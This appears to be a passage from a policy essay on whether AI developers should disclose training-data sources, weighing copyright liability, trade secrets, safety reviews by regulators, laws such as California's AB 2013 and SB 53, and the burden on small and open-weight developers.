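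A developer's liability can depend more on how it got a text than on whether it used the text for training. In 2025, a federal judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that its collection of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. Other judges may see training differently. Thirteen authors who lost a similar case against Meta asked for permission to appeal, citing conflicting decisions (Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*). A developer cannot know how much an admission will cost while the law is unsettled.

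Suppose Heron's developer took 10,000 textbooks from a pirate library. If their copyrights were registered in time, US law would normally allow damages between $750 and $150,000 per book, depending partly on whether the copying was wilful. The total could be from $7.5 million to $1.5 billion. AB 2013 has no penalty of its own, and California would probably enforce it through its Unfair Competition Law, which sets a maximum civil penalty of $2,500 per violation. It is unclear how a court would count violations, but a company that compared these figures would have a strong reason to describe the books only as "publicly available text".

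Copyright risk also affects safety reviews. A company's lawyer who wants to hide its use of a pirate library will also be nervous about disclosing the list of sources that a biosecurity reviewer needs. Confidential disclosure helps only partly, because an author's lawyers could later ask for the regulator's copy.

US aviation law offers a partial solution by barring the use of National Transportation Safety Board accident reports as evidence in suits for damages, so that investigators can look for causes without deciding who pays. Lawmakers could protect a safety reviewer's report on training data in the same way. Authors who sue could still demand the developer's own records through the courts, so the protection would not deprive them of the underlying facts. That access would also limit how much the protection encourages developers to answer frankly. The European Commission can discourage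 vague answers by fining developers for misleading ones.

### Does the safety benefit justify the loss?

xAI argues that people care how well a model performs and learn little from a description of its data. It publishes test results for that reason. For lists of broad categories, the argument has some force. Hattingh answers that collection dates can show where a model's knowledge is out of date, and that information about sources helps outsiders judge whether someone could have poisoned the data or whether test questions were in it. These are real benefits, but most of them require more detail than the published summaries contain.

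The detail a safety reviewer needs is often what rivals want as well. The full rules for filtering training data, for example, would be useful to both. This is a reason to give such detail to a regulator in confidence instead of publishing it.

Some information that is useful to a regulator is of little use to a competitor, and vice versa. A biosecurity reviewer would learn a lot from the fact that Heron's filter worked only in English, but that fact would hardly help a rival build a better model. The same is true of the list of hazardous subjects that the developer removed and the number of employees who can copy the weights. The exact ratio of code to web text could be worth millions to a competitor, but the reviewer would learn almost nothing about virology from it. A regulator that bases its requests on the risk it is investigating can often avoid asking for the most valuable secrets.

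Other industries have found workable ways to disclose trade secrets to regulators. Since 2009, tobacco companies have had to give the US Food and Drug Administration the ingredients of every brand, under confidentiality rules that the Massachusetts law lacked. Drug companies give the same agency their manufacturing processes. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, note that food companies resisted nutrition labels for decades and that drug companies called new disclosure duties overreach. This history is a good reason to doubt predictions that disclosure would ruin AI companies, but it does not prove that every AI disclosure would be harmless, because a nutrition label does not tell a rival how to make the product.

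Voluntary disclosure has been falling. Researchers from Stanford and other universities score developers out of 100 in the *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training data was among the subjects companies were most secretive about. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, which had new questions and included companies such as xAI for the first time. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. IBM disclosed enough for outsiders to reconstruct its training data, and it let auditors examine the data. This shows that a large company can be this open and stay in business, though IBM was not competing to build the most capable model.

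### Publishing the results of a review

Developers and governments also disagree with outside groups about how much the public should learn from a review. A bad result can embarrass a company without revealing any trade secret. If a reviewer reported that Heron answered 60% of a set of virology questions with its safeguards off, a rival would learn nothing about how to build Heron. Publishing the questions, or the prompts that got past its filters, would be dangerous for security reasons rather than commercial ones.

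De Mooy proposes that the US government publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed before release, how long the reviews took and what it decided. When a review led to a restriction, the government would promptly announce it and give the legal basis. The technical findings would stay secret, but not the existence or outcome of a review. She compares this with export controls on encryption, where the government published the key lengths that triggered the rules but kept its assessment methods classified.

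SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish, but it also limits this secrecy by requiring them to describe what kind of information they removed and why, and to keep the full version for five years. An official who suspects that a company is using "trade secret" to hide an embarrassing fact, such as a bad test score, then has an explanation and a full version to check.

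### Small and open-weight developers

AB 2013 has no size threshold and no general exemption for open-weight models. It applies to individuals as well as companies, and to anyone who substantially modifies a system for public use, which can include fine-tuning. A student who fine-tunes a Llama model and puts it online may have to publish a summary. The student can describe the new training examples but not the trillions of tokens that Meta used. Bernal did not decide whether the law covers systems that a developer licenses from somebody else.

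Compliance can take up a larger share of a small company's budget than a large one's. xAI says it would have to find, catalogue and summarise records for every model since 2022, and that this gets more expensive as models age. If a similar exercise cost $50,000 in legal and clerical work, a large developer would hardly notice, but a start-up with a budget of $500,000 would spend a tenth of it. A small developer with one dataset and good records, though, might need only an afternoon.

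Secret rules can also put small companies at a disadvantage. More than 25 organisations asked the White House in September to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had shown it to a selected group of technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. A start-up that plans to sell a closed model cannot prepare for requirements that only its larger competitors have read.

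Open-weight developers have already given away their model, so their data and methods may be the main commercial advantage they have left. A rival can run and modify the model but cannot easily reproduce the training that made it, and a detailed public list of data sources and proportions would make that easier. A duty to publish training data could therefore do these developers more commercial harm than it would do the maker of a closed model.
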